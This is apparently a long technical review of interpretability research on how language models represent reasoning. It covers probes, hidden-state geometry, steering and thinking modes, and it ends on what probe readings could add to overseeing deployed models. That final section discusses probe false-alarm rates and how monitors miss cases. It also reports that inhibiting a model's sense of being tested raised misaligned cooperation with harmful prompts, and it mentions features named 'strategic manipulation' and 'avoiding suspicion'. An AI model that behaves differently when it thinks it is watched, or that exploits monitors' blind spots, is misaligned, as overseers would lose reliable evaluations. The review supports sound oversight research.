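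In another test, the researchers looked at tokens that were frequent in two kinds of step. For example, an equals sign might appear both where a model recalls a formula and where it does a sum. In early layers of Qwen3-8B, the hidden states of such tokens were mixed together, but in the middle layers they separated by kind of step. The token's identity can't explain this separation, but the surrounding words could, because attention brings information from them into the token's hidden state.

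GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could reproduce every label from the text alone. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden states encode what kind of step the text expresses, but not whether the model reached its answer that way. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 matched the majority human label on 64 of the 84 steps that people also labelled.

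The classifier identified the kind of step almost as well on steps with factual errors (AUC 0.955) as on error-free steps in the same solutions (0.971). Someone monitoring a model could use such a classifier to find its deductions, but would still have to check whether they were valid.

Jeong and colleagues also prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, which weakened the signal for that kind of step. This shows that earlier text helps produce the signal. They did not test whether changing the signal changes what the model writes next.

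### The same logic in different topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, came closer to a crossed design. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, with versions of each on 20 topics and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. An argument about the weather could have the same logical structure as one about sport. They fed these texts to six models and averaged the last-layer hidden states over each step, which turned each argument into a path of points.

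The paths were compared by position, velocity and curvature. Position is the point yₜ at step t. Velocity is the change from the previous step, yₜ − yₜ₋₁. Curvature measures how sharply the path bends across three successive points, and equals 1 / R, where R is the radius of the circle through them. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), R is 0.71 and the curvature is 1.41. Curvature is zero when the three points lie on a straight line.

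The average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B were:

| What the arguments have in common | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In all six models, language is the main influence on position but has little effect on velocity or curvature. If writing in German adds the same vector c to every step, then yₜ = c + sₜ, and c cancels out of the velocity, yₜ − yₜ₋₁. The remaining difference, sₜ − sₜ₋₁, depends on how the argument develops.

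The similarities in velocity are small, though. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no similarity. Curvature gives a clearer result, but it depends on the distance between points as well as the direction of the path. Doubling all the distances in the example above would halve the curvature.

Sentence form could explain part of the result. GPT-5 wrote all versions of an argument from one template, so the fifth step may be a short "therefore" sentence in every topic and language. If short sentences tend to produce larger or smaller jumps, the paths will bend in similar places regardless of the logic. Shuffling the steps doesn't separate the effect of sentence form from the effect of logic, because it disrupts the order of sentence lengths and connecting words as well as the logical order. A better control would keep the logic and vary the length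 and wording of each step.

Zhou and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view of language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of text without understanding. But they studied only how models represent a given text, and say they cannot relate the geometry to the accuracy of a model's answers. A model could represent an argument's structure well when reading it and still fail to construct such an argument itself.

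### A direction between reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that one direction controls whether a model reasons or recalls. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they subtracted the average hidden state for questions that call for memory from the average for questions that call for reasoning, both taken at the last token of the question.

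Their choice of questions controls for format better than the Qwen3-14B experiment did. GPT-4o scored every question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, for how much reasoning it needs, and the researchers put the questions scoring above 0.5 in the reasoning group. They added open-ended questions to both groups, with mathematics problems for reasoning and PopQA for memory. Both groups also include questions in languages other than English, including Chinese. A probe that detected only whether a question was multiple-choice, open-ended or in Chinese therefore could not separate the groups.

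The questions still differ in subject and vocabulary. Reasoning questions are more likely to contain quantities and equations, and memory questions names and dates. Hong and colleagues reject a lexical explanation because the same direction separates the two groups across subjects in their plots. For one of the models, a question's position along this direction also had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. But GPT-4o scored the questions from their text, so the correlation could come from the same cues.

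Nabi's experiment suggests how much wording alone can explain. On the 400 questions matched for length, a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B separated mathematics from factual recall with 99.75% accuracy, while TF-IDF reached 96.0%, a difference of 15 questions. Random labels gave 48.8%, so the probe had not simply memorised the examples. Nabi used a much smaller model than Hong and colleagues did, and did not use MMLU-Pro, where both groups of questions share a format. Running TF-IDF on the two halves of MMLU-Pro would test the direction Hong and colleagues found more directly.

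The direction can also change with further training. Nabi compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. A new probe still separated the questions perfectly. Anyone monitoring a model with a fixed direction would therefore need to check it after each round of training.

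The best evidence that the direction matters comes from steering. Hong and colleagues pushed the models toward reasoning on reasoning questions and toward recall on memory questions:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
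| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

Steering in opposite directions helps on the two kinds of question. This is more persuasive than a gain on one kind would be, because a general improvement would not depend on the direction. However, the researchers tuned the steering strength on validation questions and compared the results only with no steering. The gains of about one point could be chance, and the larger ones could come partly from a change in output style, for example if steering toward "reasoning" makes a model write out more of its working.

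Hong and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals, as one would expect if the models remembered some of the originals. This is stronger evidence that the direction is linked to inference than a separation between benchmarks is.

Another test provides much weaker evidence. It used 184 questions, selected because LLaMA3-8B had answered them wrongly and their position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's score. Steering raised accuracy on these questions from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen from zero, and random steering would also correct some answers by luck, so the result needs a comparison with random steering.

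### Frequent behaviours and correct answers

A signal could pass all these controls and still say little about whether the model reasons well. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label behaviours in 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models, some of which also process images. They measured how much more often a model is right when a behaviour is present:

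lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

The table compares how often reasoning models and ordinary models show each behaviour, depending on the benchmark. It gives the lift in percentage points for the text-only models, and for repeated runs of one small reasoning model on the same mathematics questions:

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift, all questions | Lift, same question |
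|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Well-calibrated confidence | Roughly equal | Roughly equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

A probe trained to tell reasoning models' text from ordinary text would probably detect expressions of uncertainty, which have almost no relation to correctness when answers to the same question are compared. Across all questions, these expressions go with lower accuracy, perhaps because hard questions produce both doubt and errors. Self-correction is an exception to the claim in the paper's title, since it is much more common in reasoning models and, on the same question, goes with a substantially higher chance of being right.

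The figure for calibrated confidence is probably too high, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence suited the strength of its reasoning. It could easily have marked a confident chain of thought as overconfident because the final answer was wrong. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't remove this problem. A judge without access to the correct answer would give a fairer estimate.

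Nyandwi and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states from Qwen3-4B, and the probes detected several of the behaviours better than chance. The labels describe the text, so these probes have the same limitation as the probes for kinds of step.

### Controls and causal evidence for each signal

| Signal | What it measures | Controls passed | Controls missing or weak | Causal evidence |
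|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy boundary (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | Whether the text has just reached a correct solution | Position; single words and word pairs; similar closing phrases | A capable reader of the text; more incorrect solutions | Stopping at the signal usually preserves accuracy; no test of whether the model uses it |
| Kind of step (Jeong and colleagues) | What the current step of the text does | Word counts; position; misleading vocabulary; new benchmarks | Labels that do not come from the text | Hiding earlier text weakens the signal; no test of its effect on the answer |
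| Shape of the path (Zhou and colleagues) | Logical structure of a text the model reads | Topic; language | Sentence length and connecting words; text the model writes itself | None |
| Reasoning or recall (Hong and colleagues; Nabi) | Which kind of question the model has received | Format and language (Hong); random labels and, in part, length (Nabi) | Word counts on questions with the same format | Steering changes accuracy in opposite directions on the two kinds of question; no comparison with random directions in the main results |
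| Reasoning behaviours (Nyandwi and colleagues) | Behaviours such as self-correction in the text | Same question, for the link with correctness | A judge who does not see the correct answer | None |

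## Does thinking at inference time change the measured internal geometry?

Researchers who study a model with a thinking mode have to choose between leaving it on and turning it off. Whether thinking changes the model's measured internal geometry depends on where in the text the hidden states come from. At the end of the prompt, the architecture ensures that thinking leaves the geometry unchanged. For the text that the model writes afterwards, the question is empirical, and there is little evidence so far.

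### Why thinking cannot change the end of the prompt

Models such as Qwen3 use causal attention, in which each token position takes in information from itself and earlier positions but never from later ones. Let h(i, l) be the hidden state of token i after layer l. Each layer computes

h(i, l) = F(h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1))

where F stands for everything the layer does. Before the first layer, h(i, 0) depends only on token i. After the first layer, h(i, 1) depends on tokens 1 to i, because F uses only those positions. The same step applies to every further layer, so h(i, l) never depends on a token after i.

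If the prompt has n tokens, the model's thinking starts at token n + 1 and cannot affect the hidden state at token n in any layer. Apart from rounding errors, that state is the same whether the model goes on to write one word or ten thousand, and so are the distances, clusters and dimensions computed from such states.

Finding unchanged geometry at this position would therefore not be evidence about reasoning, because the experiment would give the same result even if thinking completely changed how the model reached its answer.

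A model's hidden states depend only on the tokens so far, so researchers can save a response and later run the model over it to recover the states that produced it.

### What the mode switch can change

Switching between thinking and non-thinking modes can still change the prompt. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch that works through a control word after the user's question. It also shows a non-thinking response from Qwen3-8B that starts with an empty thinking block, an opening marker followed directly by a closing one. If the software inserts this block before the model starts writing, the block is also part of the prompt.

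Suppose the prompts for both modes are identical up to token 205, and the empty block adds four more tokens in non-thinking mode. The hidden states of tokens 1 to 205 are then the same in both modes. But the last input token is token 205 in thinking mode and token 209 in non-thinking mode, so a comparison at "the last input token" compares two different tokens. A probe could probably tell the modes apart easily there, since the model is about to start deliberating in one case and answering in the other, but that difference would be an effect of the template.

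The switch can have a larger effect if it also selects different weights. In Path-Lock Expert, a modified architecture, every layer has two perceptrons, one for each mode, and the last control word in the input selects which one processes the whole sequence. The switch can therefore change the hidden states of words that come before it, although the text that the model writes later still cannot change them.

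Sahoo and colleagues turned thinking off in Qwen3-14B so that its style would not confound the geometry. But they read the hidden states at the last input token, which later thinking cannot affect, so turning thinking off did nothing more to prevent this confound.

The thinking setting mattered elsewhere in their study. They compared the model's responses with descriptions of each reasoning type and measured the clusters only on the 645 questions that the model answered correctly. If thinking had helped the model solve 30 more LogiQA questions, the deduction cluster would have grown from 183 to 213 points, and its estimated dimension could have changed even if every hidden state stayed the same.

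Sahoo and colleagues leave open whether hidden states in thinking mode have additional geometry. At the end of the prompt, only the template and the selection of questions could make a difference, but it is still open whether the hidden states of the response have additional geometry.

### Models still reason with thinking off

A comparison between the two modes would be easier to interpret if the model stopped reasoning when thinking was off. In practice, much of the reasoning moves into the visible response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. The last column counts words such as "wait" and "hmm" over all responses:

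| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

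They also had another model judge responses from three sizes of Qwen3. The judge found reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of non-thinking responses, depending on the Qwen3 size and benchmark.

The two models in the table differ in more than their modes, so the researchers also trained three versions of one base model. On MATH-500, the version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words. With thinking off, the version trained on both kinds of response averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words in total, but it used only one reflection word on AIME 2024. The amount of reasoning that leaks into the non-thinking mode therefore varies greatly between tasks.

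*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) found that, with thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions contained explicit inference 99.9% of the time. Across the models tested, it was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, averaged over five models, but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The paper makes no claims about computation inside the models, which could continue even when the response is a single word.

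Similar geometry in the two modes could therefore simply mean that the model reasoned in both. A difference could come from the length and style of the text. To compare reasoning with no reasoning, researchers also need answers without written steps, though the model may still do some reasoning internally.

### How far hidden states move between tokens

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far hidden states move during a response. They use two distances:

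- *Change over time:* T(t, l) = |h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)|, between neighbouring tokens at the same layer
- *Change over layers:* D(t, l) = |h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)|, between neighbouring layers at the same token

Their score, StALT, averages the change over time and gives more weight to layers with a large change over layers:

w(t, l) = exp(D(t, l)) / Σₖ exp(D(t, k))

StALT = average over t of Σₗ w(t, l) × T(t, l)

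Suppose a model has two layers. At one token, the changes over layers are 2 and 4, and the changes over time are 10 and 30. The layers' weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the token contributes 0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 30 = 27.6. An unweighted average would give 20.

In real models, the weighting puts almost all the weight on one layer. For the Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, using only the layer with the largest change gave the same results to four decimal places. StALT therefore amounts to the size of the step between tokens in one selected layer.

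Furuya and Tanimura used the score to predict whether an answer was correct, without training a probe. They compared it with several simple predictors, including the length of the response, since shorter responses were more often right. Each cell gives the AUC for StALT and then for length:

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
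| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |

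For two models without reasoning training, StALT was between 0.41 and 0.59. Furuya and Tanimura take this and the lower values on non-STEM subjects as a sign that the score reflects reasoning and not just correctness. But for the Qwen3 models, length also predicts correctness less well on non-STEM subjects, so part of this pattern is visible without looking inside the model. For SmolLM3 and gpt-oss-20b, token count predicted correctness better than StALT on every benchmark.

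StALT still predicted correctness when the researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's responses to MATH-500 by length, which is evidence that it does not just measure length. However, length can vary within such coarse groups, and the check covers only one model and benchmark. The AUC also compares answers to different questions, so the score may partly reflect difficulty. The researchers ran each experiment five times, so they could control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question.

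They also tested a version based on the cosine similarity of neighbouring tokens, which reflects only direction. It often scored below chance for the Qwen3 models, and they conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not in its direction alone. On GSM8K, however, this version's AUC for the Qwen3 models was 0.16 to 0.19. Reversing the sign of the score gives 0.81 to 0.84, so direction alone predicted correctness about as well as StALT did. Cosine similarity is lower when hidden states turn more between tokens, so this result suggests that they turn more in correct solutions.

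### Does this movement increase with thinking?

Furuya and Tanimura also compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with the fully trained Qwen3-4B, run with thinking off and with thinking on. On 472 mathematics problems from s1K-1.1, StALT and accuracy were both lowest for the base model and highest with thinking on. Responses with thinking off were only slightly longer than the base model's.

On GPQA-Diamond, StALT was highest with thinking off, where responses were shortest. Turning thinking on almost tripled response length and substantially raised accuracy, but StALT fell to the base model's level. If StALT measured how much a model reasons, this result would mean that thinking added no reasoning, even though it improved the answers.

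Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the longer text contains many tokens that recall facts or compare options, which lower the average. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by scoring calculation and recall separately. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and thinking also produced much longer text on s1K-1.1, where the score rose.

Differences in wording could contribute to both results. The distance between the hidden states of two neighbouring tokens depends partly on which tokens they are, and thinking text contains different words from a polished answer. Leaving out the initial token vectors, as Furuya and Tanimura did, does not remove this influence, because each later hidden state still includes the initial vector. In the comparison with the base model, distances could also differ because training can change the overall scale of hidden states. Doubling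 every state would double every distance without changing what the states encode.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to reduce the need for reasoning by putting DeepSeek-R1's solution to each problem in the prompt. They supplied half the solution, the full solution, or the full solution plus the answer. Accuracy rose and responses got much shorter. The average StALT across all responses first fell and then returned almost to its starting level, although it fell when correct and incorrect responses were averaged separately.

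The overall average score can stay the same while the averages for correct and incorrect responses both fall, because correct responses have higher scores and became more common. Suppose correct responses average 10, incorrect ones average 6, and half are correct, so the overall average is 8. If both groups' averages fall by one point and three quarters of responses are now correct, the overall average is still 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.

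Furuya and Tanimura conclude that supplied reasoning replaces internal computation. However, supplying reasoning also changes which problems are in each group, because problems the model can solve only with help move from the incorrect group to the correct one. If these problems score lower than the others in the correct group but higher than the others in the incorrect group, both averages fall even if no individual score does. Comparing each problem's scores with and without the supplied reasoning would avoid this.

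They also trained Qwen3-4B on R1's solutions to the same problems. StALT fell steadily while accuracy rose slightly, which they interpret as a shift from reasoning to memorised patterns. Both fell on GPQA-Diamond, which was not part of the training. They acknowledge that their interventions do not isolate a single causal mechanism.

### Hidden states after the thinking has ended

A learned classifier can detect patterns that a single distance misses. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a small network to rank several solutions to the same problem by the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. They mostly used Qwen3 with thinking off, but also tested both modes on MATH-500. The accuracy below is for the highest-ranked of eight solutions. The AUC compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which controls for difficulty:

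| Model | Mode | Hidden states used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Non-thinking | Answer | 67.1% | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking | Thinking and answer | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking | Answer only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Non-thinking | Answer | 77.6% | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | Thinking and answer | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | Answer only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

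Most of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the model solving more problems with thinking on. The AUC is more relevant to the geometry, because it measures how well the hidden states distinguish right from wrong solutions. The hidden states of the answer after thinking did this better than those of a non-thinking response. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during thinking often reflect a provisional idea that the model later corrects, whereas those of the answer come after the correction.

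The result with the full text may also be weaker because the network averages its step representations before it computes a score. If a response has 95 thinking steps and 5 answer steps, the answer makes up only 5% of that average. The AUC of 0.884 may also be based on few problems, since it can include only those with both right and wrong solutions, and there are fewer of these when a model solves most problems.

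StALT gave the opposite result on MATH-500. Its AUC for the same two models was 0.78 and 0.70 on the thinking text but 0.63 and 0.55 on the answer. The two studies do not contradict each other, because whether the thinking or the answer is more informative depends on the measure. Furuya and Tanimura measured the size of steps across different problems, while Li and Zhu trained a network to compare solutions to the same problem.

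### Low-dimensional paths

A manifold is a curved surface of any dimension, such as a crumpled sheet of paper. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded a hidden state for each token a model wrote in response to general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In the deeper layers, these states often had an intrinsic dimension below ten, although each contained thousands of numbers. The models' stored vectors for single tokens had a far higher intrinsic dimension.

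They argue that good reasoning needs a low dimension together with a high "information volume". For T hidden states of d numbers each, with the average subtracted and the results placed side by side in a matrix Z, this volume is

V = ½ log det(I + (d / T) ZZᵀ)

Here Zᵀ is Z with rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. V is large when the states spread out in many directions. The researchers combine it with the dimension of the path, D, and the dimension of the stored token vectors, D₀, in a single score:

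H = log(D₀) × V / exp(0.1 × D)

When they ranked models by H, the order closely matched the order by benchmark performance, with rank correlations above 0.9.

Model size could explain much of this agreement. Larger models tend to do better on benchmarks, and they usually have wider hidden states, which increase d and therefore V. Longer responses can also increase V, so a thinking mode could raise it just by making the model write more. In an idealised case where all states have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, ignoring the subtraction of the average, V is (T / 2) × log(1 + d / T). With d = 4,096, this is about 187 for 100 tokens and 814 for 1,000.

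The controls do not resolve this. In one, the researchers shuffled the order of tokens before recalculating D and V. If they shuffled the recorded states, neither value could change, since both depend only on where the points are, not on their order. In another, they shortened the paths to rule out response length as the cause. They report that the controls "did not reproduce" the compact manifolds, which for shortened paths would suggest that length does matter.

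Ma, Luo and colleagues describe their score as correlational. They also don't compare thinking on with thinking off, so their results don't show whether thinking produces the low dimension. Their values can't be compared with the dimensions of 20.6 to 33.6 that Sahoo and colleagues found, because those come from a different estimator and describe clusters of different questions rather than the path of one response.

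### Do base models already have the representations?

Thinking mode might depend on representations that a model had before reasoning training. Training could then change how often the model backtracks or plans without creating new internal structure for either. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* supports this view for backtracking, since a steering vector from a base model made the reasoning version backtrack.

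Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, provide indirect evidence for the related idea that a model's abilities are shared between its thinking and non-thinking modes. They examined a method that trains a model with thinking off to imitate a copy of itself that has thinking on and is also given the correct solution. They report that the solution hardly changed the copy's predictions, and that the trained model improved mostly by adopting the behaviour of the thinking mode. The evidence concerns outputs, so it doesn't show that hidden states in the two modes are alike.

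Other results suggest that training does change the geometry. Galichin and colleagues found almost none of their 46 reasoning features in the base model, and Nabi's direction between mathematics and recall rotated by about 63 degrees during reinforcement learning. These findings are still compatible with reuse, because training could keep a representation while rotating it. The rise in StALT from the base model to non-thinking mode on s1K-1.1 could come from new representations, more frequent use of old ones, or a change of scale.

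An ordinary model like Qwen3 uses the same weights in thinking and non-thinking modes, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the tokens, meaning the template and the text written so far. Wang and colleagues attribute the leakage of reasoning into non-thinking mode to these shared weights. They gave each mode its own perceptrons in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared it with an ordinary model trained on both modes. In non-thinking answers to AIME 2024, reflection words fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, and accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. This shows that separate weights can help separate the two modes' behaviour, but it doesn't show how their internal geometry differs.

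### Equal geometry does not mean equal states

Two sets of hidden states can have the same dimension and the same distances and still differ at every point. Take three states with two numbers each and rotate them by a quarter turn around the origin:

| State | Original | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| C | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Both before and after, the distances are 2 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and √5 between A and C. Any measure based only on distances, such as TwoNN, must give the same result for both sets. The information volume also stays the same, and so does StALT if every layer rotates in the same way.

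The rotation can change a probe's output. Suppose a trained probe applies the label "deduction" when the first number is above 2. It labels B and C as deduction before the rotation and none of the three afterwards. The information is still there, and a new probe could get it from the second number. But the model's later layers have fixed weights and respond to particular directions, so a rotation could change what the model does.

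If a study found the same dimensions with thinking on and off, the model could still be processing the problem differently. A change in dimension would not prove that its reasoning had changed either, since a longer or more varied text could also cause it.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Because Qwen3 has the same weights in both modes, researchers could separate the effect of the switch from that of the text:

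1. Take problems with altered numbers, so that recalling a known solution gives the wrong answer. Have the model solve each one several times with thinking on, with thinking off, and with instructions to give only the answer.
2. Add the same short phrase, such as "The answer is", at the point where each answer would begin, and record the hidden states at its last token. This excludes differences caused by the identity of the token.
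3. Copy the thinking text word for word into a non-thinking response, run the model over it and record the same states.
4. Repeat this with two altered texts. One keeps the inferences but expresses them in a plain style and at a different length. The other is thinking text of similar style and length about a different problem.
5. Train a probe for an intermediate result of the calculation in one condition and test it in the others. Then find the rotation that best aligns the conditions on some problems, and test the probe again on the rest.
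6. Copy the recorded states from a thinking run into an answer-only run on the same problem, and check whether the model's answer changes.

If the modes differ at first but not when their contexts contain the same text, the text caused the difference. If thinking about another problem produces the same geometry, that geometry reflects style or length. A probe that fails in the other mode but works after the rotation would show that both modes encode the same information in different directions.

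The strongest evidence that thinking changes how the model processes a problem would be a difference in internal geometry that remains when the thinking is written in a plain style but disappears when the thinking is about another problem. Copying internal states from a run with thinking into a run without it should then also move the model toward the answer it reached by thinking, and do so more often than copying states from a different problem.

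## What could probe readings add to the oversight of deployed models?

How an overseer should respond to a probe's alarm depends on what the model was doing at the time. For example, a probe might predict the model's final answer and raise an alarm when it becomes confident well before the text reaches an answer. If someone has asked for the capital of Australia, the alarm means only that the model wrote more than it needed to. The extra text harms nobody, though early exit could save the computing time.

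Suppose that a bank uses the same model to decide whether to freeze accounts. The model writes a page weighing both options, but the probe already gives "freeze" 97% at the first line. This reading deserves attention, because the customer or a court may later take that page as the explanation for the decision. But it doesn't show that anything went wrong. The account may have broken an explicit rule, which would make the decision easy. The model may also have reacted to the customer's surname, or to an instruction that a fraudster hid in a payment reference. The probe would give the same reading in all three cases, because it was trained only to predict answers.

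The overseer can look for the reason by changing the surname or deleting the payment reference and running the model again. This takes several runs per case and some idea of what to change, so it is practical only for a small share of decisions, which a probe could help to choose.

### How many alarms would be right?

Serious misbehaviour is probably rare in ordinary use, which limits how far an overseer can trust a single alarm. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 traces (records of a model's reasoning and actions) are of real concern, and that a probe detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

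- *True alarms:* 100 × 0.90 = 90
- *False alarms:* 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. In general, if a share p of traces is of concern, and the probe flags a share d of those and a share f of the others, then

share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The probe in this example is very good. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of trace, these rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.98. A probe with an AUC of 0.76, which Sarfati and colleagues reported for forecasts, would detect only about 26 of the 100 at the same false-alarm rate, and 5% of its alarms would be right.

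A second check on the flagged traces can help a great deal, provided that it makes different mistakes from the probe. Suppose that it confirms 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. The table compares this with a check that shares most of the probe's mistakes and so confirms 60% of the false alarms:

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
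| Probe alone, with 0.1% of traces of concern | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Probe and a check with different mistakes | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Probe and a check with similar mistakes | 72 | 297 | 20% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, adding a check that makes different mistakes from the probe would reduce the reviewers' work from about 98 hours to 20, but the system would miss 28 of the 100 traces of concern instead of 10. Rerunning the model with a changed input is a good candidate because it doesn't rely on hidden states or on the model's stated reasons.

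The second check can't recover those first 10 because they never reach it. They are also hard to count. A reviewer who read a random 500 of the 9,415 traces without an alarm would more likely than not find none of the 10, and could easily conclude that the probe misses nothing.

The model's own confidence is another possible check. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studies probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. At every model size above 410 million parameters, output confidence detected hallucinations about as well as probes or better. The paper recommends combining the two but doesn't test this. It argues that probes are useful because they can give a reading before the model writes anything, so a system for medical or legal questions could block an answer or look up documents first. Detecting hallucinations with probes did not provide a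 way to correct them, since attempts to do so by steering failed in all seven models.

### What developers report doing

Internal readings are easier to use for auditing a model before release than for monitoring every conversation, because specialists can study a few transcripts at length and false alarms do less harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, has sections on estimating how often the model is aware of being tested without mentioning it in its text, and on inhibiting its internal representations of being tested.

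In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result, that inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests. Or asking itself whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask itself this in real use. Mowshowitz also reports that, by at least some measures, the inhibition made the model write less about being tested without much affecting its unstated awareness of it.

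For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic identified the causally important features using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. These estimates are better evidence than activation alone, but whether the names fit the features still needs testing. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also describes probing the model's activations for signs of concerning behaviour or reasoning.

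Monitoring live conversations requires a method that uses little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. It also cites proposals for misuse detectors that reuse hidden states the model has already computed, so that no second language model has to process the full output. Misuse is easier to probe for than genuine reasoning, because a person can often label a request for help with a cyberattack just by reading it.

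### Content that a model represents but does not write

A probe can find only what its trainer thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that needs no labels. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes a hidden state and ranks the words that the state makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

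The researchers first calculate how a tiny change in the hidden state at one token would change the final-layer states at that token and at all later ones. This gives a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix Jₗ for each layer l. To read a hidden state h, they compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(Jₗh))

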